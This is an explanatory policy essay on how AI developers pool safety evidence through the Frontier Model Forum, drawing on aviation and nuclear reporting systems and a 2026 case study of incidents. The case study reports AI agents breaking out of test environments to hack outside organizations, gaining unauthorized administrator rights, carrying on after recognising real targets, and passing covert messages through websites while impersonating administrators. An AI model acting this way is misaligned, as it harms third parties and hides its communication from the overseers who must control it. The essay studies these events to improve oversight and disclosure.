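The nuclear industry also learned from a failure to pass on a warning. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. They noticed their mistake in time to protect the core. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn its other customers, but the lesson hadn't reached the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania when a similar valve stuck open there in March 1979. They made much the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

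A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and before the end of the year the utilities had founded INPO, the institute whose event reports were at issue in the *Critical Mass* case. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other utilities also inspects each member's plant, watches people work, and reports to the company's chief executive. INPO grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5, and keeps the report and the grade confidential.

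Visiting review teams address a weakness in the FMF's arrangement because they can find what a member would never have volunteered. The FMF's published terms describe members sending information to one another, but no visits by reviewers. The closest AI equivalent is probably the 2025 exchange in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, but neither company could examine the other's logs or monitoring.

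The grades have consequences even though the public never sees them. Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes an annual meeting where INPO's president showed the chief executives each plant's name and grade. A poor grade also raises a utility's insurance premiums, because the utilities' mutual insurance company takes INPO's assessments into account when it sets them.

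The title of Rees's book, *Hostages of Each Other*, is his explanation for why this works. After Three Mile Island, the utilities believed that the public and the regulator would not forgive another accident, whoever caused it. Each company's future depended on the worst-run plant in the country, so each had a reason to make the others improve. The Price-Anderson Act also makes them share the cost of an accident. If damage claims exceed the plant's own insurance, every US reactor owner has to contribute, up to a limit of well over $100 million per reactor.

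Rees attributes INPO's influence partly to fear and partly to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, which can shut a plant. A utility that ignored INPO knew it might face the NRC next. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO had little effect on its own, though it criticized the plant's management privately for years. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the company's leadership a scathing assessment, and the top executives left.

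INPO identified the problem early, and its letter helped to remove the people responsible, which supports the view that consortia can help. But INPO knew for years that a member's nuclear plant was badly run while the people living near it did not, and peer pressure worked only after the regulator had acted. The case illustrates the difference between pooling evidence to improve members and pooling it to inform outsiders.

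The NRC sees some of this evidence. Its staff can read a plant's INPO evaluation but normally don't take a copy, so the report stays out of the agency's files and can't be obtained through public-records requests. An AI panel could likewise read evidence in a reading room without keeping copies, but it couldn't then show that evidence to its own readers.

### WANO and the governments' system

Chernobyl made the problem international. A 1975 accident at the Leningrad plant had revealed dangerous behavior in the same type of reactor, but the Soviet authorities hadn't properly passed the lessons on to operators elsewhere. In May 1989, three years after Chernobyl, the world's nuclear operators met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). WANO extended peer review across borders, with teams from several countries visiting each other's plants, and its members came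 from both sides of the Cold War. The FMF, whose members are all American, has nothing comparable.

WANO gives its review to the operator and does not publish it. After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, critics objected that nobody outside the industry could tell what WANO had found at a plant or whether the operator had acted on it. WANO defended confidentiality on the grounds that operators would hide their problems from reviewers who published them. But it accepted that its reviews had been too infrequent and too narrow. That October its members agreed that WANO would review every plant every four years instead of every six and cover more subjects, including emergency preparedness and the storage of spent fuel. They also promised more openness about WANO's work, but the reviews stayed confidential.

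WANO's defense is plausible, and the same reasoning explains why pilots wouldn't report to the FAA. But it does not explain why WANO couldn't publish less sensitive facts, such as the date of each plant's last review and the share of its recommendations the operator had carried out. With those facts, outsiders could have judged the system without reading the reviews.

Governments share reports separately through the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which dates from the early 1980s. It belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Nuclear Energy Agency, an arm of the OECD group of mostly wealthy countries. National authorities, usually the regulators, submit reports on events at their countries' plants and what caused them. Only participating countries can see the database, but the two agencies publish a summary of the lessons every few years.

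| | WANO | The governments' reporting system |
|---|---|---|
| Who contributes | Plant operators | National authorities |
| What they share | Peer reviews and event reports | Reports of selected events |
| Who can read it | Members | Participating governments |
| What the public gets | General information | A summary every few years |

The same event can be reported to both systems. The government can report it without the agreement of the operators' association, because the regulator already knows about it through its own reporting rules. The IAEA also sends review teams to plants at a government's invitation, and normally publishes their fairly frank reports after a short period unless the government objects.

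### Five conditions, applied to AI

Aviation and nuclear power got evidence flowing under somewhat different conditions, and frontier AI meets few of them.

| Condition | Aviation | Nuclear power | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent custodian | Yes: NASA and MITRE | No: the operators run INPO and WANO | No: the members run the FMF |
| Regulator with legal power | Yes | Yes | No US agency licenses models |
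| Many contributors | Dozens of airlines and thousands of individuals | Every operator | Six companies |
| Standard data | Partly | Partly | Hardly |
| Shared loss from any accident | Partly | Yes, partly by law | Unclear |

INPO is the best evidence that firms can share candidly without an independent custodian, because its members fund and govern it, as the FMF's do. In these cases, though, the more independent custodians release more to the public. NASA publishes individual reports, ASIAS releases aggregates and safety measures, and INPO and WANO keep their reviews private. Three kinds of custodian are too few to prove a pattern, and NASA's reports come from individuals, which may affect what gets published more than the custodian does. Even so, the FMF resembles the custodians that release the least.

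The FAA's most valuable offer was a promise not to punish, which matters only to people who expect punishment. In the earlier invented example, immunity that removed 60 of the firm's possible loss of 100 would be enough to make it share. If only 5 of the 100 came from a regulator, immunity would cut the cost of sharing from 26.7 to 25.8, still above the benefit of 20, so the firm would not share. American developers are probably closer to the second case. The government did force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, but it used export controls, which have no standing arrangement that grants immunity in return for data. The FMF's warning that badly designed reporting duties would discourage sharing therefore omits the fact that the FAA could offer immunity only because it could impose penalties.

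The AI industry can't easily add developers, but it could add contributors by collecting reports from developers' employees, as NASA does in aviation. A researcher who saw a company ignore a sabotage test could write to a custodian outside the industry without needing approval from three reviewers. The researcher would be one of thousands, but readers might still guess the company, and the report could contain trade secrets or dangerous knowledge that NASA rarely has to handle. The government would also need to protect reporters from their employers, not just from itself, because AI researchers, who don't need a license, could still lose their jobs.

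Standard data may be the easiest condition to work on, because aviation never fully met it either. Airlines categorize their pilots' reports inconsistently, and one airline told the 2013 auditors that it captured only 60 to 75% of its flight data each month because it was short of maintenance staff. MITRE translated each airline's reports into a common set of categories without waiting for everyone to agree, and it shows members how their data quality compares with the rest. An AI custodian could do the same with records of blocked agent commands, but only if the firms let it read the records instead of sending only a total. The FMF's draft scale for jailbreaks would help with one category of finding, but not with near misses.

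Rees's argument about shared loss is the hardest to apply to AI. In 1979 most American electricity customers couldn't choose another utility, so no company could gain customers from a rival's accident, whereas a customer who distrusts one AI model can switch to another in minutes. Airlines are a better comparison, as OpenAI's Chris Lehane suggested in September, because they compete for passengers and still cooperate on safety. But airlines mostly fly the same few types of aircraft through the same airspace, so what one learns from a near miss is often directly useful to the others. AI developers have a similar shared interest in reports of jailbreaks that work on everyone's models, but much less in reports of a fault in one company's training.

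A disaster at one AI developer might quickly lead to strict rules for all of them. INPO, WANO and NASA's system were all set up after accidents that had frightened the people involved, whereas the FMF's founders acted before any comparable AI accident. Nuclear operators could also inspect every plant whose failure would hurt them, because every plant's operator belonged to INPO or WANO. If a model from xAI or a Chinese developer caused an accident comparable to Three Mile Island, the FMF's members would share the damage without having had any way to inspect that developer.

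## What the agent incidents of 2026 show

In the summer and autumn of 2026, it became public that AI agents from four of the FMF's six members (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) had broken into other organizations' computer systems, mostly while the developers or their contractors were testing the agents. No similar case involving Amazon or Microsoft seems to have become public. The damage was small compared with Three Mile Island, but the incidents are a good test of the FMF's pool. Each one embarrassed the firm concerned and could have taught the others something. Because outsiders eventually heard about the incidents, one can ask which members knew early enough to warn the rest.

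### Six cases and their dates

The dates below come from the companies' published accounts where available, and otherwise from press reports, mainly the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Irregular, a contractor in Tel Aviv, runs cybersecurity tests for several developers.

| Developer and target | When it happened | When the developer knew | Whom the developer told privately | Who made it public |
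|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Weekend of July 11 | July 20 | Hugging Face, July 20 | Hugging Face, July 16, without knowing the source; OpenAI, July 21 |
| Anthropic: three organizations | April or later | July 24 | Irregular and two of the organizations, July 27 | Anthropic, July 30 |
| Meta: one company | Not public | Probably late July, from Irregular | Not public | The Information, August 5; Meta confirmed it that day |
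| Anthropic: a fourth case | January | August | The affected parties, date not public | Anthropic, September |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July, from Irregular | The three companies and US authorities, dates not public | The Wall Street Journal, September 18; Google confirmed it that day |
| OpenAI: an Australian government website | June 18 | Not public | The Australian government, by September 24 | Australia's prime minister, September 24 |

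Hugging Face was the first to disclose the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from end to end. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI didn't know at first that it was the source of the attack, either. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* notes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day of the disclosure to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On July 20, OpenAI asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had found while investigating its own systems. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident. For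 four days, OpenAI had held the evidence that would identify the attacker while thinking that it might itself be a victim.

### Whether anyone knew in time

The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases involved the same contractor, Irregular, and the same fault. Irregular's test machines had internet access, but the developers thought they did not. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Irregular called Meta's case "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. ANI's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* also links Irregular to OpenAI's case, but that case had a different cause, and a warning about the contractor's setup would probably not have prevented it.

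Such a warning would have suited a pool unusually well. "Check whether Irregular's machines can reach the internet" gives rivals no commercial advantage, names no model, and puts part of the blame on a company outside the consortium. Both *L* and *C* in the earlier inequality would be small. The FMF's three categories may not cover a fault in a contractor's setup, but the members would have had little reason to object to hearing about it. If Anthropic had noticed its January case at the time and told the others, it could have avoided its later cases, and Google could have checked its tests before May.

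Anthropic didn't know about its own incidents until it searched its records. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began the search on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and by the next day had found three cases among 141,006 test runs. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection, and the two victims that Anthropic reached hadn't detected anything. The evidence had been in Anthropic's files for up to three months, and finding it took about a day once Anthropic had a reason to look. A release rule or promise of anonymity could not have brought the finding into the pool earlier, because no member knew about it.

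Anthropic initially missed the fourth case because, to disclose quickly, it had relied on an AI agent to pick out the relevant records, and the agent overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, the outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. If Anthropic had reported "three cases" to the pool in July, the report would have been made in good faith but wrong, and it would have left out the earliest case.

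Anthropic's explanation changed too. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had repeatedly stated that they were in a simulation. By September it thought it should have avoided "such strong claims" about what the models believed. It now put much of the blame on the models, saying they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had pursued their task recklessly. Members who had acted on the July version would have checked their contractors and perhaps not looked hard at their own models, so a pool that passes on early warnings also has to pass on corrections.

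OpenAI is the only member known to have had an early warning sign. According to the Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, agents in separate OpenAI tests had been leaving messages for one another since May, and on July 4 staff learned from an outage that agents had gained administrator rights on an internal system. OpenAI revoked the rights, patched the system and continued training. A week later its agents attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

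The July 4 outage was a near miss much like the hypothetical case of the blocked coding agent, and OpenAI seems to have treated it as an internal security problem. If OpenAI had told the other members that day, and Anthropic had reacted as quickly as it did to the public announcement, Anthropic would have found its three cases by July 7 instead of July 24. The organizations whose credentials its models had taken could then have changed them 17 days sooner, although the warning would have come too late for Google's victims in May. But Anthropic's staff probably wouldn't have responded to a short note about a rival's outage as they did to a front-page story.

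OpenAI may have had an earlier chance to warn the other members, before the attack on Hugging Face. Its agents also used an old German-language wiki as a message board, and Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI seems to have known about this many months before it became public in early September. He doesn't claim to be certain, and "many" may be too strong, because the agents only began posing as the site's administrator on May 26. But OpenAI would still have had that chance if it knew by June.

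### How the warning traveled

After OpenAI's public announcement on July 21, the warning reached the other FMF members quickly, apparently without the FMF's involvement. The announcement prompted Anthropic's search. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27, and Irregular says it had notified "all relevant labs" by the end of the month. Google and Meta therefore seem to have heard from a contractor about a problem that a fellow FMF member had found.

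In its July post, Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing, thanked Irregular, and encouraged other developers to search their own records, but did not mention the FMF. Irregular said it was preparing a white paper on containing models during cybersecurity tests. One might have expected the FMF to write that paper, since its *AI-Cyber Workstream* aims to develop a shared understanding of safety evaluations in this field.

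The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) doesn't appear to have issued any public statement or alert about the incidents. On September 10, its website listed no technical reports, research updates or public comments later than March 9. The March document, *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), lists "Rogue Action" by agents first among four security concerns. Anthropic, an FMF member, had already had such a case in January, about two months earlier, but nobody had discovered it yet.

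The absence of a public alert is only weak evidence that there was no private one. Suppose someone starts with a 50% estimate that the FMF circulated a private warning in July. If it did, the companies might still have publicly credited only OpenAI and Irregular, say 80% of the time, because the agreement restricts sharing to members. If it didn't, they would certainly have credited only those two. The public accounts credit nobody else, so the estimate should fall to 44%. The FMF could settle the question without revealing any member's findings by publishing the date of its first alert, if there was one.

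### Who told the public

Anthropic published within six days of learning what its models had done, whereas Meta had probably known for about a week when The Information broke the story, as The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* recounts. Meta confirmed the story the same day and promised a full retrospective, so it may have been planning to disclose the case itself.

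Google told the three companies and the federal authorities about the event, but it said nothing publicly for about seven weeks, until The Wall Street Journal asked. According to ANI, Google argued that the event didn't warrant disclosure because the model had done no damage and had stopped each time it recognized a real company's systems. It compared the episode to a bug bounty program, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. "In this case, the model acted appropriately," said Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering.

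Those points suggest that Google's victims were lucky, but they only weakly justify Google's silence. If Google's account is right, the finding was partly good news, and safety researchers would have wanted to compare it with Anthropic's cases, in which one model recognized that its target was real and carried on, while another stopped. Google also declined to say which version of Gemini was involved, so outsiders still cannot make that comparison.

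Google's silence also fits Dye's explanation of why firms can withhold bad news. Once Anthropic had named Irregular, anyone could suspect that the contractor's other clients had the same problem. But until reporters settled the question in September, outsiders couldn't be sure that Gemini had run in a faulty environment, so Google faced no visible consequences for saying nothing.

People not bound by the FMF's agreement disclosed several other cases. The UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers leaving its own systems on July 28. According to Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures*, it told the software platform GitHub, which its tests had affected, and published a report on August 4. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations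 in 10 of 122 runs. The institute traced 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not the same fault as in the Irregular case. The institute, a government body, had thus published figures on two FMF members' models about a week after noticing the transfers.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the Australian case after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained that the company had taken too long. Transluce, a research lab, found failed attempts to hack a Canadian government website in May and June, though it couldn't confidently link them to OpenAI. Reuters, drawing on six independent investigators, identified ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used to pass messages, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than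 first thought*. In October, the research organization Epoch AI reported in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* that agents in another contractor's test had probed its site and impersonated its staff.

Victims could also be more forthcoming than developers. In late July, Hugging Face published an in-depth account of the attack when OpenAI had offered seven bullet points, according to the headline of Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI's technical report followed four weeks later.

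The known accounts credit developers, victims, governments, outside investigators and reporters, but never a consortium. They might read the same even if the FMF's pool had worked perfectly, because the public record shows which incidents came out and who revealed them, but not what members told each other in private or whether a tip from one member led another to find an open connection in its own tests.

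### A vendor's count

Manifold Security, an AI security company, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents did something harmful that their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger contained 59 incidents on October 30, dating from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 12% of the disclosures (about seven of the 59) gave the exact model and version, and 24% (about 14) fully explained the root cause.

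Manifold is a vendor with a commercial interest in the problem looking serious, and it decides what goes in the ledger. Its figures on missing details are easier to trust than its total, because anyone can read a disclosure and check whether it names the model.

The 70-day median probably understates the delay, because the ledger can include only incidents that have become public. The day before the Journal's report, it would not have included Google's case. If 20 more incidents from the same period are still secret after more than 70 days, the median of all 79 would be the 40th shortest delay instead of the 30th, and so longer than 70 days. How much longer depends on the ledger's other entries.

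The figure also combines the time a firm took to notice an incident with the time it then kept the incident private. Anthropic's earliest cases in the July post went unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic then kept them private for six days. Google's went unnoticed for about two months and stayed private for another seven weeks. Both firms took at least three months from event to publication, so they look alike on Manifold's measure, although Google didn't intend to publish at all. A panel judging how candid developers are would need the date each firm found out, as well as the date of the event.

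Even a complete list of public incidents would cover only a small part of what the developers are investigating. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a September Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Most of these may be trivial. OpenAI told ITPro that its review included "spam-like activity" and had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face incident. It also said that the field had no "clear standard for reporting misalignment" and that it was developing a framework. OpenAI helped found the FMF three years earlier, so it evidently doesn't regard the members' agreement as such a standard.

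### What reached the UN panel

The UN's scientific panel was able to use some of this evidence. Its first thematic brief covered the attack on Hugging Face and was published in September, less than three months after the attack. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports the panel's finding that around 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR had published the same figures in August, after OpenAI brought in two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behavior. The panel could therefore work from public documents.

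In this case, a finding reached an international panel from a developer without going through a consortium. Hugging Face detected and announced the attack, OpenAI admitted responsibility, outside evaluators studied the records, and the panel drew its conclusions. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the brief and encouraged experts from frontier labs and safety institutes "to engage" further, evidently because he thinks the panel could use more than the labs have published.

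This route depended on a victim noticing and being willing to say so. OpenAI researchers described the July 4 outage at a security conference on August 5 while explaining the attack that followed. If the agents had stayed within OpenAI's own systems, the company would have had little reason to mention the outage in public, and the panel would probably never have heard of it. The other FMF members would have known only if OpenAI had decided to tell them.

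## Rules that decide whether pooled evidence reaches a panel

When an incident has no victim to report it, as with OpenAI's outage of July 4, evidence about it needs another way to reach a panel. A consortium could provide one if its rules gave somebody the power to release what members share. Several such rules are possible, but each could lead firms to share less if they expect more to be released.

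### Votes, vetoes and delays

The easiest reform is to publish the release rule, whatever it is. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, complained that "details on implementation and use are unclear" in the FMF's agreement. Publishing the rule would not reveal any findings, and a panel that knew the rule could judge what it means when the pool releases nothing.

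A bolder reform is to remove the single-firm veto. In the earlier invented example, a panel sees 18% of all alarming findings if each of the six members has a veto, and 63% if four votes are enough to release a finding. Firms might contribute fewer findings without a veto, but the panel would still see more unless the share they contribute fell from 70% to below about 20%.

That comparison doesn't account for which findings firms withhold. Suppose that 20 of every 100 alarming findings are severe and that, without a veto, firms contribute 70% of the other 80 but only 5% of the severe ones.

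| Findings a panel sees | Every firm has a veto | Four votes of six |
|---|---|---|
| Less severe (out of 80) | 15 | 50 |
| Severe (out of 20) | 4 | 1 |

The number of releases rises from about 18 to 51, but the panel misses three of the four severe findings it would otherwise have seen. Counting releases alone would therefore make the new rule look like a success.

A time limit might keep more of the severe findings in the pool. The firm whose model failed could hold a finding back for 90 days while it fixed the fault, and then the other firms would vote on releasing it without that firm. Security researchers who find flaws in other companies' software often work to a similar deadline. In the earlier inequality, the prospect of onward release raised the chance of attribution to 12% and the firm's cost to 22, more than the 20 it gained by sharing. If a fix during the delay cuts the possible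 loss from 100 to 60, the cost falls to 17.2 and the firm shares again. A panel that reports once a year can tolerate a 90-day delay. The delay helps less with dangerous capabilities, which a developer often can't patch.

### A custodian outside the industry

Under any voting rule, competitors still judge one another's findings. An independent custodian, as MITRE is for the airlines, could instead hold the evidence and apply a written rule to decide what reaches a panel. Sharing would carry less competitive risk, because firms could give the custodian test details that they would not show a rival. But they would have to trust outsiders with files that a court might demand. Airlines accepted that arrangement, and AI firms might well prefer it for their most embarrassing findings.

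Funding is a weak point for any custodian of pooled evidence. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US body to test the strongest models before release. He wrote that its funding would have to be substantial and "likely mostly come from industry", according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). A custodian would also depend on industry money, though on a smaller scale. If the firms could cut its budget after it released evidence they disliked, it would soon become more cautious about what it released. Fixing payments several years ahead would make such cuts harder.

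A custodian that deletes contributors' names, as NASA does, can't reveal them under subpoena, but it also can't match a later correction to the original report. Anthropic, for example, had to add a fourth case and a new explanation to its account of its own incidents within weeks. Issuing a random receipt number for each contribution would solve this, since the firm could file corrections under that number without giving its name.

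### Tests on record before the results

A panel can't ask for the result of a test it doesn't know about. In the earlier example of safety scores from 0 to 100, a firm could hide any score below about 24 if outsiders were 90% sure that it had run the test, but only scores below about 9 if they were 99% sure. A register in which firms list their tests before running them would push outsiders' confidence towards 99%. Leading medical journals adopted the same idea in 2005, when they stopped accepting clinical trials whose sponsors hadn't registered them before enrolling patients.

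When tests are registered, the fact that a result was not released is itself evidence. Suppose a registered test was equally likely to go well or badly, and a consortium's unanimous vote passes 26% of bad results and 90% of good ones. If the consortium releases nothing, there is an 88% chance that the result was bad.

Firms would object that publishing test plans shows rivals what a coming model is for. A firm could instead post a cryptographic hash of its plan before testing and publish the plan itself a year later. A hash is a short string calculated from a document. Anyone with the document can recalculate the string, but in practice nobody can work back from the string to the document. If the firm had rewritten the plan after seeing the results, its hash wouldn't match the one posted. A firm could still try a test informally and register only what it expected to pass, or never publish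 a plan that led to a bad result, so the register should show how many of each firm's plans remain unpublished. Near misses don't fit in a register, because nobody plans them.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of those assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A panel can compare the framework with the summaries and ask about any assessment missing from the summaries.

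### Questions from the panel

If Best's notes on the 1973 meeting are right, the US government heard that vinyl chloride caused tumors at 250 ppm only because an official asked. A panel with a right to question the consortium could likewise obtain evidence that a narrow definition would leave out.

The incidents of 2026 give a better reason for such a right. Anthropic learned of its own cases only when it searched its records. A release rule covers only evidence that someone has already found, but a question such as "Has any of your test environments had internet access that nobody intended?" would have prompted the same search in every company that received it.

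A series of narrow questions can reveal a single firm's data, just as repeated totals can, so the custodian would have to refuse some and limit the number each year. A firm that fears questions may also keep less detailed logs. The panel should publish every question with the answer or refusal. That would meet part of the Umeå group's request for a public record of submissions, and readers could draw their own conclusions from a refusal to answer a simple question.

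### Checking what was held back

An outside auditor could read a sample of the findings that members decided to withhold. If a pool holds 200 unreleased findings, ten of which should have been released under its own rules, an auditor who reads 30 at random has an 81% chance of reading at least one of the ten. The auditor could also publish how many findings of each kind the members released and withheld, which would let a panel correct for an unbalanced selection without seeing the withheld findings.

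SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but the developer must normally describe the nature of what it removed and explain why, and it must keep the full text for five years. If the FMF did the same for each finding it withheld, an auditor would have a record to check against.

Such an audit can't detect what a firm never contributed. That requires access to the firm, which the largest developers have now promised to give an auditor. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia met White House officials on December 3, and Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quotes the government's statement afterwards. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so this section uses only the quoted commitments. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to have minimum standards for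 internal controls by January 31, 2027. These commitments would cover xAI, which is outside the FMF's pool, but not Amazon or Microsoft, which are in it. An auditor normally reports to the company that hired it, so a panel would benefit if the contract let the auditor confirm publicly that the company had given the pool every finding that met the agreed definitions.

Dissenting notes can preserve doubts that editing would remove. For example, the University of Michigan researchers' doubts about the vinyl chloride limit disappeared in a rewrite, but later readers would have seen them if the researchers had been entitled to attach a page of their own. In a consortium of six members, a dissent signed by a company would come close to naming the firm concerned, so the right should belong to the researchers who did the work and to the consortium's staff. Firms would probably be almost as willing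 to share findings, since they have already handed them over by the time anyone disagrees about the wording, but they might start writing vaguer first drafts.

### Ways around the consortium

A panel also loses evidence if a firm treats sharing it with the pool as a substitute for sharing it with anyone else. The FMF's members could prevent this by adding one sentence to their agreement, saying that each member remains free to answer a panel about its own models and may not cite the agreement as a reason to refuse. This should not harm the pool, because it would not expose any other member's findings.

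Employees could also bring evidence to a panel. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, but only if they report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone responsible inside the company. It would not protect a researcher who wrote to the UN panel instead. A short amendment could add the panel's secretariat to the list, though companies would reasonably ask how a body that exists to publish would protect their trade secrets.

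Some firms have also promised direct disclosure. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". They agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of frontier models. Google, Meta, and the US and Chinese governments had not signed, and nobody has explained how the signatories would enforce the pledge. A panel can still ask Anthropic and OpenAI for the disclosures they promised.

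### Should near misses be reportable by law?

The Frontier Model Forum wants legal reporting duties to be narrow and separate from voluntary sharing, partly because it fears that sharing would trigger a report. Its May 2026 brief also argues that broad definitions would bury serious reports under trivial ones, vague definitions would lead companies to count differently, and short deadlines would produce reports written before anyone understood the cause.

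Some of this has proved right. An office that received all the tens of thousands of episodes reportedly under examination in September would have needed a large staff to find the few that mattered. Anthropic's first account of its own incidents was incomplete. California addresses this problem by letting developers file amended reports, so a short deadline need not leave a false record.

In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published on September 18, 2026, the research organization GovAI argues that existing reporting duties miss too much. It notes that several jurisdictions had reporting laws, but people learned of the year's incidents by other routes. California officials said that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons among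 developers. GovAI would require developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use, and it wants independent investigations of the serious ones.

Two of its less contentious recommendations would help a panel a good deal. They would require developers to preserve specified data and to make it easier to tell whose agent did what. Anthropic found its January case in August because it still had the records. A company that deleted its logs after six months could truthfully have reported finding nothing. With better attribution, Hugging Face would have learned sooner whose agents had attacked it.

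GovAI and the FMF disagree less than they seem to. The FMF complains that firms fear penalties, and GovAI proposes trying out safe harbors, which protect firms that report early and candidly. One FMF member, OpenAI, has asked for mandatory reporting of the existing, narrow kind. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, describes a June blueprint in which OpenAI proposed writing California's, New York's and Illinois's laws into federal law and then overriding the states.

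The real disagreement is over near misses. The FMF says they belong in voluntary channels, but that argument depends on how well those channels work. The FMF has published nothing to show that members use its own channel for near misses, and no public account of the July 4 outage mentions a warning to other members.

A law could split the category by requiring a report whenever an agent enters a system or gains rights without authorization, whether or not any harm follows. That would have covered the break-ins at outside companies and the July 4 outage, but not the coding agent whose copying attempt a monitor blocked. Blocked attempts would stay in the voluntary pool, and the regulator would receive a yearly count of them. Before any of these incidents happened, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) made the general case for combining kinds of reporting. The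 blocked attempt would still count as an incident under the working definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which includes events that could have caused harm but didn't.

### What existing duties would give a panel

Three sets of rules already require frontier developers to report something.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
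|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Depends on severity |
| Regular reports | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same | A report on each model before release |
| What the authority publishes | Yearly anonymized figures, due from January 2027 | The same, from January 2028 | No equivalent in the code |

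The California and New York deadlines shrink to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the New York law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS, describes the EU's sliding scale.

California's definition of a "critical safety incident" mostly covers events in which someone was hurt. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and in a way that materially raises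 catastrophic risk. None of the 2026 break-ins clearly qualifies. New York's definition is almost the same and its deadline is shorter, so its office will get the same few reports sooner.

California's first yearly report is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It may list few incidents or none, even though agents from four companies got into other organizations' computers during the year it covers. A panel could cite that figure, and its readers could easily mistake the low count for a sign of safety.

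The underlying reports won't reach a panel. California exempts them from its public-records law and lets officials share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. New York's office may share its reports with other government agencies. Neither law provides for sharing them with an international body. New York's penalties are small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. A first fine is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any developer large enough to face the full set of duties, so immunity from it would give developers little incentive to be candid.

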